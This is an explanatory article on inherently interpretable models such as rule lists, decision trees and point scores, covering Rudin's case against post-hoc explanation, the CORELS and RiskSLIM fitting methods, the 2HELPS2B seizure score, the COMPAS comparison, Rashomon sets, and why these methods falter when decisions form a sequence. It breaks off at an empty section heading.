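# Inherently interpretable decision models and their limits for sequential decision-making

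## What interpretable models and sequential decisions are

An inherently interpretable model is a statistical or machine-learning model simple enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation. The best-known kinds are short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees, and point scores like those doctors add up at the bedside. People wrote such models by hand long before computers could fit them to data. A 1928 criminological score gave parole candidates points for traits thought to predict a violation. Programmers built rule-based expert systems in the 1970s, and doctors have devised hundreds of scores.

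Most of these models are used for one-shot decisions, which can be judged case by case because they do not affect later cases. A sequential decision changes the situation in which later decisions are made. For example, when someone with diabetes injects insulin at noon, the dose affects their blood sugar at six, so a good noon dose also keeps blood sugar manageable in the evening.

No single definition of interpretability fits every field. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with expert knowledge of the domain, such as the knowledge that a certain risk can only rise with age. For tables of meaningful features, the usual constraint is sparsity, which means using few features and few rules. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021),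 in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that sparsity is rarely enough, since people distrust a model that looks too simple for its subject.

A post-hoc explanation is a second model or summary made afterwards to describe a black box, which is a model people cannot follow because its calculations are too complicated or its owner keeps them secret. The same rules can be a post-hoc explanation or an inherently interpretable model, depending on whether they make the decisions. Suppose an analyst fits three rules to the predictions of a hospital's neural network. The rules are a post-hoc explanation as long as the network makes the decisions, but they become an inherently interpretable model if the hospital uses them in place of the network.

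### Three forms and how to read them

Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, will have dangerously low blood sugar (a "low") during the coming night. The rules and numbers that follow are invented, with glucose in millimoles per litre. A rule list for the task could run:

```
IF bedtime glucose is below 6 AND the patient exercised today, predict a low
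ELSE IF the patient had a low in the past two days, predict a low
ELSE predict no low
```

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. Order therefore carries meaning, because the second line covers only patients whom the first line passed over. A decision tree can use the same three facts:

```
Bedtime glucose below 6?
   yes -> exercised today?            yes: predict a low   no: predict no low
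   no  -> low in the past two days?   yes: predict a low   no: predict no low
```

In a decision tree, the reader answers the top test, follows the matching branch to the next test, and ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Take a patient with a bedtime glucose of 5.5 who did not exercise but had a low yesterday. The rule list predicts a low, but the tree does not, because that branch of the tree doesn't consider yesterday's low. The two forms are still closely related. Rudin and colleagues point out that every rule list is a one-sided tree, and that anyone can turn a tree into a rule list by writing each path to a leaf as a rule.

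A scoring system works by addition:

```
Bedtime glucose below 6: 2 points. Exercised today: 1 point. Low in the past two days: 1 point.
Total of 2 or more: predict a low
```

The same patient scores 3, so the model predicts a low. A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and whole-number coefficients, some of which may be negative. Weak signs can add up, so a patient with normal glucose who exercised and had a recent low also reaches the threshold. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists for categorical data in which features interact in complicated ways. They note that doctors and courts like scoring systems because people can memorise them.

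### Simulatability and decomposability

These examples are readable mainly because they are tiny. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished several properties it had been used for. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to use the inputs and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time.

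For trees, this involves two demands: following the path one case takes and understanding the whole tree, which can be far larger. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 leaves. A nurse could trace one patient through it in a minute and still not know its output for other patients.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own, but it is less strict about the model as a whole. The condition "bedtime glucose below 6" meets this requirement, while a threshold on a weighted mixture of fifty sensor readings does not, even in a short list of rules. Even parts that seem intuitive can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

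He concluded that no model form is interpretable in itself, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later work has kept his terms but has struggled to measure the properties they describe. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, classing trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. They find no objective scale for comparing interpretability across such different forms, so they use structural proxies such as tree size. These proxies are easy to calculate, but only tests with people can show whether they understand a model.

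### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should use an inherently interpretable model rather than try to explain a black box. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

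Even when an explanation reproduces a model's predictions, it can rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Yet COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

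Other objections concern how COMPAS is used. A judge who knows that the current crime was unusually serious cannot tell how much to adjust a score whose workings are hidden, and may not realise that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of surveys will contain an error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list of three rules, which an algorithm derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

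That comparison shows that a secret, expensive score was unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about complicated models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with machine learning, and Rudin suspects that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

The main objection to her programme is that readable models may predict less well. Lipton had already warned that transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short run at the expense of better health care in the long run. Rudin replies that the trade-off between readability and accuracy is largely a myth when the data consist of structured, meaningful features. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

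Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. A finite dataset usually allows a large set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Statisticians call this the Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin and colleagues derive a rough test from this. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on a problem, searching for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

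Measurements on fixed datasets partly support her. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles beat decision trees and rule lists, though by a limited margin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, studied additive models, which sum one readable curve per feature. Billa and colleagues count that work as strong evidence against a trade-off.

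Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found instead that black boxes performed better on average than readable models. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Over 13 real datasets, four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a plain linear model 0.883. The comparison did not include rule lists, small trees or scoring systems. It also used fixed datasets, so it did not test the cycle of reading, correcting and refitting a model, on which Rudin's reply partly depends.

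Rudin and colleagues deny any general conflict between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy to some extent, particularly when a model is extremely small. The size of the reduction depends on the problem. All of these figures come from one-shot predictions.

### When one decision changes the next

A prediction can stop being true once people act on it. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of it and their risk would no longer have been lower.

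Researchers describe sequential decision problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In insulin dosing, an example Rudin and colleagues also use, the state is the set of facts used to choose a dose: current glucose, recent meals, exercise and the insulin still active from earlier doses. The action is the number of units to inject. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for a given state and action. For example, when glucose is high, 4 units might bring it into the healthy range with probability 0.7, leave it high with probability 0.2 and push it too low with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still affects what happens next.

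The reward is a number that scores each step. Let it be +1 if the next reading is in range, −1 if it is high and −3 if it is low. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and the return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually discounted. A policy π is then judged by its expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

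Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows dose number $t$, counting from zero, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible runs in which the patient follows π. The discount factor γ, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose that a large dose brings glucose into range at the first reading, too low at the second, and back into range at the third, while a smaller dose leaves it too high at the first reading and in range at the next two. With γ at 0.9, the discounted rewards total 1 − 2.7 + 0.81 = −0.89 for the large dose and −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71 for the smaller one. With γ at 0.3, the large dose has the higher total, 0.19 against −0.61. Someone who treated the dose as a one-shot decision and looked only at the first reading would also choose the large one.

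The number of possible futures multiplies at each step, so adding them all up soon becomes impractical. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, breaks the sum into single steps. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the best possible policy. In the equation, this value equals the expected immediate reward of the best action plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The best action is the one that maximizes this total, which need not be the one with the largest immediate reward.

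In the dosing example, let the values be 8 for a reading in range, 6.6 for a high one and 2 for a low one, and let γ be 0.9. From a high reading, 4 units give an expected reward of 0.2 and an expected next value of 7.12, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 7.12, or about 6.6. If 2 units would leave glucose high with probability 0.6 and bring it into range otherwise, their total is about 6.2, so 4 units is the better dose. Its total matches the value of 6.6 assumed for a high reading, as the equation requires.

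Solving the equation for every state gives the unrestricted optimal policy, which has the highest expected return of any policy, however complex. The equation includes no preference for short policies. If five features describe the patient and each has ten levels, there are 100,000 states, and the optimal policy may need a separate entry for each. A readable policy would have to compress those entries into something like the rule list above, with doses in place of predictions.

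Researchers developed the arguments for readable models mostly around single predictions rather than sequences of decisions. Lipton mainly discussed supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. He left reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring, for future work. Rudin's main examples are single predictions of re-arrest or credit default. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues listed interpretable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges, and they knew of no general method for making deep neural-network policies transparent while keeping their performance. Why have researchers fitted rule lists, small trees and scoring systems mostly to one-shot decisions, and how far can such models serve as policies when each action changes what comes next?

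## Building a rule list or scoring system for a single decision

One-shot decisions are convenient to model because each past case has its own outcome. A clinic can run a candidate rule list over last year's patients and count the mistakes. Rudin and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the allowed model that minimises the sum of its average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) and a penalty for being hard to read. Fitting methods differ mainly in the models they allow, the loss they use and the way they search.

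### From records to a readable model

Most exact search methods accept only yes-or-no features, so the builder first has to turn an age or a glucose reading into tests such as "aged 18 to 20". The cut-offs can shape the result. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) fitted rule lists to the Florida records that ProPublica had gathered on COMPAS. It replaced ProPublica's youngest age band, which covered everyone under 25, with finer bands, and most of the rules in its final lists use one of these. Offering the algorithm every possible cut-off avoids the choice, but it turns one measurement into dozens of features, and the search may run out of time or memory.

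The builder then chooses a form of model. Lists and trees can handle features that matter in combination, and they suit decisions with more than two options because each rule or leaf can name a different treatment. A scoring system can't express combinations, but it makes "what if" questions easy to answer. One published score for sleep apnea gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for an index of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 for women. Anyone who scores above 1 should have a diagnostic test. A woman of 50 with an index of 41 scores −2. If she develops hypertension, her score rises to 2 and she should have the test, unless she brings her index below 40, which takes her back to 0.

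The choice between a list and a tree depends partly on how one measures size. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites an old result that lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and more. But a tree of depth three has up to eight leaves, and an equivalent list may need about as many rules, which most people would not consider short. In practice, a list works best when a few unusual groups stand out from a large default group.

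A size limit can be a hard cap, such as five features, or a penalty for each extra rule. Builders usually try several limits and compare the results on records not used for fitting. They should also train a stronger model on the same training data, such as a random forest, which averages hundreds of trees. If the forest does much better, the readable model may lack a useful feature, a finer cut-off or one more rule.

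Rudin and colleagues describe an imaginary doctor who wants a seizure score and has about 70 clinical variables. The doctor first tries ordinary regression followed by rounding, but the resulting score uses only one feature and predicts poorly. Using software, the doctor then finds that a large ensemble of trees is much more accurate, and that a set of point scores is almost as accurate as the ensemble. Some of these scores leave out age, which the doctor expects to matter, so the doctor requires the score to include age and searches again. The last step is to test the score on new patients.

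### How CORELS finds the best rule list

For decades, most algorithms built lists and trees greedily. They picked the first test that looked best, then the second, and never revised earlier choices. Bayesian Rule Lists, which Letham and colleagues published in 2015, gives every possible list a prior probability that favours short lists, then makes random changes to a list and tends to keep those that fit the data. It can undo early choices, but when it stops, nobody can tell whether a better list exists.

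Angelino and colleagues removed that doubt with CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. The builder first generates a stock of candidate conditions, each made of one or two features, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". CORELS then looks for the list *d* that minimises

$$R(d)=\ell(d)+\lambda K$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules before the final "else", and λ is the penalty per rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

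The search begins with an empty list that makes the same prediction for everyone. CORELS tries each condition as the first rule, then each remaining condition as the second, and so on. The rules chosen so far, in order, form a prefix. Each rule predicts the most common outcome among the cases it captures, so the search only has to choose conditions and their order. Even so, the about 122 conditions from the re-arrest data can form 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four.

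CORELS avoids checking most of them because of how people read a rule list. The first rule that applies decides the case, so no later rule can change a prediction that the prefix has already made. The prefix's errors are therefore permanent. If $\ell_p$ is the fraction of all cases that the prefix captures and gets wrong, and $K_p$ is its number of rules, then every list *d* that starts with this prefix satisfies

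$$R(d)\ \ge\ \ell_p+\lambda K_p$$

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 nights and sets λ at 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 150 nights, so its objective is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. CORELS next evaluates lists that begin "if the patient exercised today, predict a low". This rule applies to 500 nights and is wrong on 200 of them. Even if later rules classified the other 500 nights perfectly, the objective would be at least 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. Because this exceeds 0.18, CORELS can discard every list that begins with this rule. With 122 conditions, that eliminates 14,641 lists of two or three rules and far more longer ones. The bound assumes that a prediction doesn't change any other case, so it fails when decisions form a sequence.

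Further bounds shorten the search. A prefix with a bound of 0.175 passes the test above, but any extra rule would add at least 0.01, so no extension of it can beat 0.18. A rule that captures fewer than 1% of cases always adds more in penalty than it removes in error. Two prefixes with the same conditions in different orders capture the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the better order. Angelino and colleagues found that they could not solve most problems of realistic size without discarding these reorderings.

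When no prefixes remain, the completed search proves that the best list found is optimal. On data with hundreds of conditions and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove it was optimal. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen penalty and the conditions supplied. The search cannot find a better cut-off that was not among those conditions, and the list's accuracy on new cases still has to be tested.

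Researchers have since extended this kind of search to trees, which are harder to search because both branches below a test can keep growing. One such algorithm, GOSDT, minimises the loss plus a penalty for each leaf. Rudin and colleagues compare it with CART, a greedy method from 1984, on Monk 2, a classic artificial benchmark. CART's tree has 16 leaves and classifies 69.4% of test cases correctly, while GOSDT's has nine leaves and classifies 73.2% correctly.

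The advantage is often smaller. On the re-arrest data, Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS, CART and several other methods. Even then, an exact search helps explain why a small model predicts badly. A greedy tree may do so because of the size limit, the features or the search, whereas a provably optimal tree rules out the search. However, the computing time for an exact search can grow exponentially with the number of features. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that a run of about ten minutes could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features.

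### Whole-number points: SLIM and RiskSLIM

Experts have traditionally built scores by choosing the points themselves or by fitting a regression and rounding its coefficients. Rounding can seriously damage the model. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients of 5.3 and 6.1 and many small ones between 0.31 and 0.05. Rounding leaves only the 5 and the 6, although the small terms together may have mattered a good deal.

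Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, made the whole-number requirement part of the fitting. Their method, SLIM, considers only whole-number points and minimises the fraction of cases the score gets wrong plus a penalty for each feature with non-zero points. The resulting score gives a yes-or-no decision at one threshold. A doctor often needs a probability instead, because a patient with a 10% risk and one with a 45% risk may need different care even if both fall below the threshold.

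For that purpose Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed RiskSLIM. A patient's total $s$ is the sum of their points plus a constant, and the predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. RiskSLIM chooses the points $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+C_0\,\lVert w\rVert_0$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 if patient $i$ had the event and −1 if not, $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of features with non-zero points, and $C_0$ is the penalty for each such feature. The builder also restricts the points to a short range, such as −5 to 5. The first term is the logistic loss, which is largest for confident mistakes. A predicted risk of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whether or not the event occurs, while a predicted risk of 95% gives a loss of 3.0 if it does not occur. Minimising this loss tends to produce calibrated risks, meaning that about 27% of patients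 with a predicted risk of 27% go on to have the event.

Ordinary regression software fits coefficients by adjusting them in small steps that reduce the loss. This doesn't work when the coefficients must be whole numbers, and trying every combination takes too long because ten features with eleven possible values each give 26 billion combinations. Integer programming narrows the search by branching. The solver first allows fractions and might give a feature 2.4 points. It then splits the problem in two, one version with at most 2 points for that feature and one with at least 3, and repeats the process in each. It drops a branch if the best possible result there is worse than a whole-number solution it has already found.

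Standard solvers of this kind handle only linear functions, but the logistic loss is curved. RiskSLIM therefore approximates the curve from below with planes that touch it at chosen points, and adds planes where the approximation is too loose. Earlier algorithms had to solve a complete integer problem before adding each plane, and they tended to stall. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, the older approach stalled in its 86th round and still had a poor scoring system after six hours. RiskSLIM, which adds planes during its branch-and-bound search, found a good scoring system in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

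Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding methods on six public datasets, allowing at most five features per model. For recognising poisonous mushrooms, plain rounding gave an AUC of 0.890, and its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 22 percentage points on average. RiskSLIM had an AUC of 0.989 and an average difference of 1.8 points. On telemarketing data, plain rounding removed every feature, so it gave all customers the same risk.

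Ustun and Rudin also built much better rounding methods, which round 1,100 regressions and keep the best result. These matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the telemarketing data and on predicting income, so integer programming is not always necessary for a good AUC. Integer programming is more useful when the builder adds further requirements, because rounding easily violates them.

*FasterRisk* (2022) reduced the wait to minutes. The algorithm finds many varied, sparse models with fractional coefficients, then tries different multipliers on each before rounding. A multiplier of 3, for example, turns coefficients of 0.33 and 0.67 into 1 and 2, where plain rounding would give 0 and 1. The conversion to risk then divides the total by 3. The user gets a collection of good scores and can choose the one that makes the most medical sense.

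### A worked example: the 2HELPS2B seizure score

Patients with brain injuries can have seizures that nobody sees, so intensive care units monitor them with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Working with Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM on 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals to predict whether a patient would have a seizure in the next 24 hours. That happened in 12.5% of cases. From 87 variables, the algorithm selected six:

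| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| A pattern with fast or sharp activity on top of it | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
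|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has a head injury. His EEG shows periodic discharges on the left side about once a second, which earn 1 point for the pattern and none for its speed. Separate epileptiform spikes add 1 point, and a seizure two years ago, reported by his family, adds another. He has no overlying fast activity or brief rhythmic discharges, so his total is 3 and his risk is 50%, four times the average in the data. If brief rhythmic discharges appear on the next recording, his total rises to 5 and his risk to 88%.

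The risks come from the logistic formula with a constant of −3, so a total of 3 points gives $s = 0$ and a risk of 50%. Each additional point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A doctor who suspects that the seizure two years ago was really a faint can remove its point and read off a risk of 27%.

2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819 in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. The doctors later asked for a quicker score with at most four variables and rules about which ones could appear together. RiskSLIM took under 20 minutes to find the best score that met all 20 additional constraints. That score had an AUC of 0.801, so the doctors could see how much the AUC would fall before deciding whether to use it.

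Hospitals have adopted the original score. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that added 2HELPS2B to its EEG reports to guide how long doctors monitored each patient. Continuous monitoring is expensive and scarce. In September 2025, *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applied the score to 670 routine EEGs, which are more widely available.

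When a score is easy to calculate, people can easily apply it to questions it was not designed for. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examined whether the score could also indicate which critically ill patients would wake up or die in hospital, and concluded that its findings did not justify using the score alone to do this.

### The re-arrest rule list against COMPAS

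The best-known test of a small model against a proprietary one compares CORELS with COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's records of people in Broward County who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 6,907 records with no missing data and predicted who would face a new charge within two years. They evaluated CORELS with ten-fold cross-validation and counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more, on its scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of re-arrest.

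CORELS averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one part of the data to another, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. The lists behind the 66.5% figure differ slightly from the one Rudin quotes. In most of the ten rounds, the rule for people aged 21 to 23 covered only those aged 21 or 22. In the remaining rounds, the list also had a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Random forests, support vector machines and six other methods did no better.

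The result is good evidence that COMPAS's 130-odd questions added no accuracy on these records at that cut-off. Broader conclusions run into several objections:

- **Home advantage.** CORELS learned from Broward County records and faced a test on other records from the same county. Courts use COMPAS across the United States, and the comparison did not try either model elsewhere.
- **Lost detail.** COMPAS distinguishes ten levels of risk. Reducing them to yes or no makes the comparison simple, but it ignores the difference between a 5 and a 10. A risk score would be a fairer rival than a list of yes-or-no predictions. On a separate dataset of 22,530 released prisoners, RiskSLIM's five-item score had an AUC of about 0.70.
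- **Low accuracy.** Since 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge, predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Both models improve on that by only about 12 points. Angelino and colleagues accept that the justice system's data do not support highly accurate predictions.
- **The outcome itself.** The records show who faced new charges, which depends on policing as well as on behaviour.

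A readable model can still be unfair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white defendants. The main comparison excluded race as a feature, and when Angelino and colleagues added it, none of the optimal lists used it. They suggest that the disparity may come from age and criminal history, since black defendants in these data were younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The list makes that explanation easy to check and debate, but it treats the defendants no differently from COMPAS.

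Angelino and colleagues add that their rule lists make predictions and should not set policy by themselves. A list does not predict whether detaining someone would prevent a crime, and the objective used to build it gives equal weight to wrongly flagging a person and missing a re-offender.

How errors are weighted mattered more in a second test, which used records of people whom New York police had stopped and searched to predict who carried a weapon. Logistic regression and two other methods found more of the weapons than CORELS but also raised more false alarms, so the better model depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search. On a larger set of these records, CORELS compared well with a hand-rounded score that Goel and colleagues had built by reducing a regression with 7,705 variables to three items worth 3, 1 and 1 points. With a threshold of 2 or more, their score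 found fewer than 25% of the weapons. The CORELS lists found at least 40% on average while flagging well under a quarter of the stops.

### Why accurate simple models often exist

Three rules can be as accurate as a random forest. Rudin attributes this to a large Rashomon set, meaning that many models are nearly as accurate as the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the set's size with the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of all models of a given kind that belong to the set.

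The argument compares a complicated family of models with a simpler family inside it, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple model within distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, every model within δ of the ball's center is nearly as accurate as the best. The center has a simple model within δ, so at least one simple model is nearly as accurate as the best. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, there are at least as many accurate simple models as balls. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the argument with polynomials, where the simple models have a lower degree.

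Noise helps to explain why the set is so often large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines data in which chance partly determines the outcome. For example, two 24-year-old men with the same record may leave jail, and only one is re-arrested. A model that uses only age and record must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. When the data contain many such pairs, a flexible model that fits the training data closely will do badly on new cases. Analysts who see this move to simpler families of models, in which a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best. Semenova and colleagues report that this share is often large for tabular data from criminal justice, health care, lending and education.

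Both assumptions in the argument can fail. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct problems with a tiny Rashomon set, though most real tables do not seem to behave that way. The other assumption, that a simple model always lies close by, gets harder to satisfy as the size limit tightens. A polynomial of lower degree is simpler but may still be far too long to work through by hand, so the theorem does not guarantee a good list of three rules. The Rashomon set is also hard to measure for a real problem, and the rough test that Rudin and colleagues propose, comparing very different algorithms, rests on an unproven hypothesis. Comparisons of readable models and black boxes, including Selbæk and Hammer's (2026), still find gaps on some data, so the builder has to fit a stronger model to check for one.

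The argument also applies only to models trained on real outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that approximating an already chosen model with a simpler one generally reduces accuracy. Real outcomes are noisy, so many different models fit them about equally well. The chosen model's outputs don't contain that noise, and a simpler model counts as wrong wherever it differs from them, even if it would have predicted the real outcome just as well.

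## Why these methods do not carry over to sequences of actions

CORELS, RiskSLIM and similar methods assume that the outcome of a past case stays the same whatever the model predicts for the other cases. To check whether a problem meets this condition, a builder can imagine that one past decision had gone the other way. If later cases would then have looked different, or would have called for different actions, the problem is sequential.

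### Telling sequential problems from similar ones

Many decisions recur without affecting one another. A hospital may apply the 2HELPS2B seizure score to hundreds of patients a year, and no patient's score changes another patient's risk. But decisions can affect one another when equipment runs short. If the hospital has four EEG monitors for ten patients, each monitor it assigns leaves fewer for the rest. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar shortage among COVID-19 patients, whose health changed from day to day while they competed for the same ventilators. A model of all the patients at once would have been too large to solve, so the paper models a single patient and adds a penalty for ventilator use, which represents the needs of the other patients.

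Gathering facts step by step for one decision can also look like a sequence of actions. A doctor in a hurry may want an answer after two questions and a more careful one after five. For such situations Heid, Hanselle and colleagues (2024), in *Learning decision catalogues for situated decision making*, fitted families of scoring systems that run from very simple to more demanding. Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2026), in *MSL*, extended a related model, the scoring list, to decisions with more than two options. The user looks up facts in a fixed order, adds points for each option, and may stop after any fact. Their example guesses a footballer's position, and its first lines are:

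| Fact | Forward | Midfielder | Defender | Goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes many shots | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Has long playing time | −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

For a player who takes many shots, the totals after the first fact are 2, 3, 1 and −3, so the list predicts midfielder, with a probability of about 66%. If the player also has long playing time, the totals become −1, 2, 3 and 0, and the prediction changes to defender, with a probability of about 70%. Looking up the second fact gives the user more information without changing the player's position, so ordinary labelled data are enough to fit the list. Heid and colleagues took theirs from the career statistics of 5,449 professionals.

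The stages of a scoring list do depend on one another, because each stage keeps the facts and points of the stages before it. The best model with two facts may not extend the best model with one. With five facts, four positions and seven permitted point values, there are about 2 × 10²² possible lists, so Heid and colleagues build theirs greedily. But this dependence is only between parts of the model, and every candidate list is still applied to the same players.

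Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found a similar divide between classification and other tasks for decision trees in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*. They treat building a tree as a decision problem in which an agent is penalized for checking features before it commits to an answer. For classification tasks, they can rewrite this problem as a fully observable MDP and solve it efficiently. For other tasks, the agent has to learn a policy under partial observability, which they describe as an open problem.

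Insulin dosing is sequential because each dose changes later glucose readings. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that finding the best tree for a single-step MDP is the same problem as finding the best classification tree, with action costs in place of error penalties. The two problems differ when the MDP has more than one step.

### Actions do not come with correct labels

Suppose a factory has a machine that it can either run or repair. The job lasts two steps, and later rewards count in full. The numbers are invented:

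| State | Run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +3, and the machine becomes Worn | −2, and the machine becomes Good |
| Worn | −4 | +1 |
| Good | +5 | not available |

The unrestricted optimal policy runs the machine in Start and repairs it in Worn, which earns 3 + 1 = 4. Repairing first and then running the machine in Good earns −2 + 5 = 3.

Fitting a tree to this problem as if it were classification would require the correct action for each state. But the correct action in Start depends on another rule of the same policy, the one for a worn machine. If the policy repairs a worn machine, the correct action in Start is to run. If the policy runs a worn machine, running in Start leads to a total of 3 − 4 = −1, and the correct action is to repair. In the seizure data, whether a patient had a seizure did not depend on the score the doctors later built.

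The analyst can replace the missing label with a number, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The sum has the same form as in the Bellman equation, with $P$ for the transition probabilities, but $v(s')$ is the expected return under the rules that will apply, which may not be the best ones. With γ equal to 1, the formula gives 3 + 1 or 3 − 4 for running in Start, depending on the rule for Worn. Changing a later rule therefore changes the training data for the earlier ones.

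Grand-Clément and colleagues use this point to argue against solving the MDP without any size limit and then fitting a small tree with the optimal actions as labels. An optimal action at one step is optimal only if optimal actions follow it. If the small tree chooses a different action at a later step, the labels for earlier steps may be wrong, and a tree that fits them closely may be a poor policy.

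The values are also hard to learn from experience when rewards come late. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that receives its reward only on reaching its destination. The reward reflects every turn and lane change but does not show which of them helped. Scoring actions by their immediate rewards avoids this difficulty but ignores later consequences, in the factory example as in the insulin one. In Start, running the machine always gets the highest score, even if the policy will then run the worn machine.

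### The cases depend on the policy

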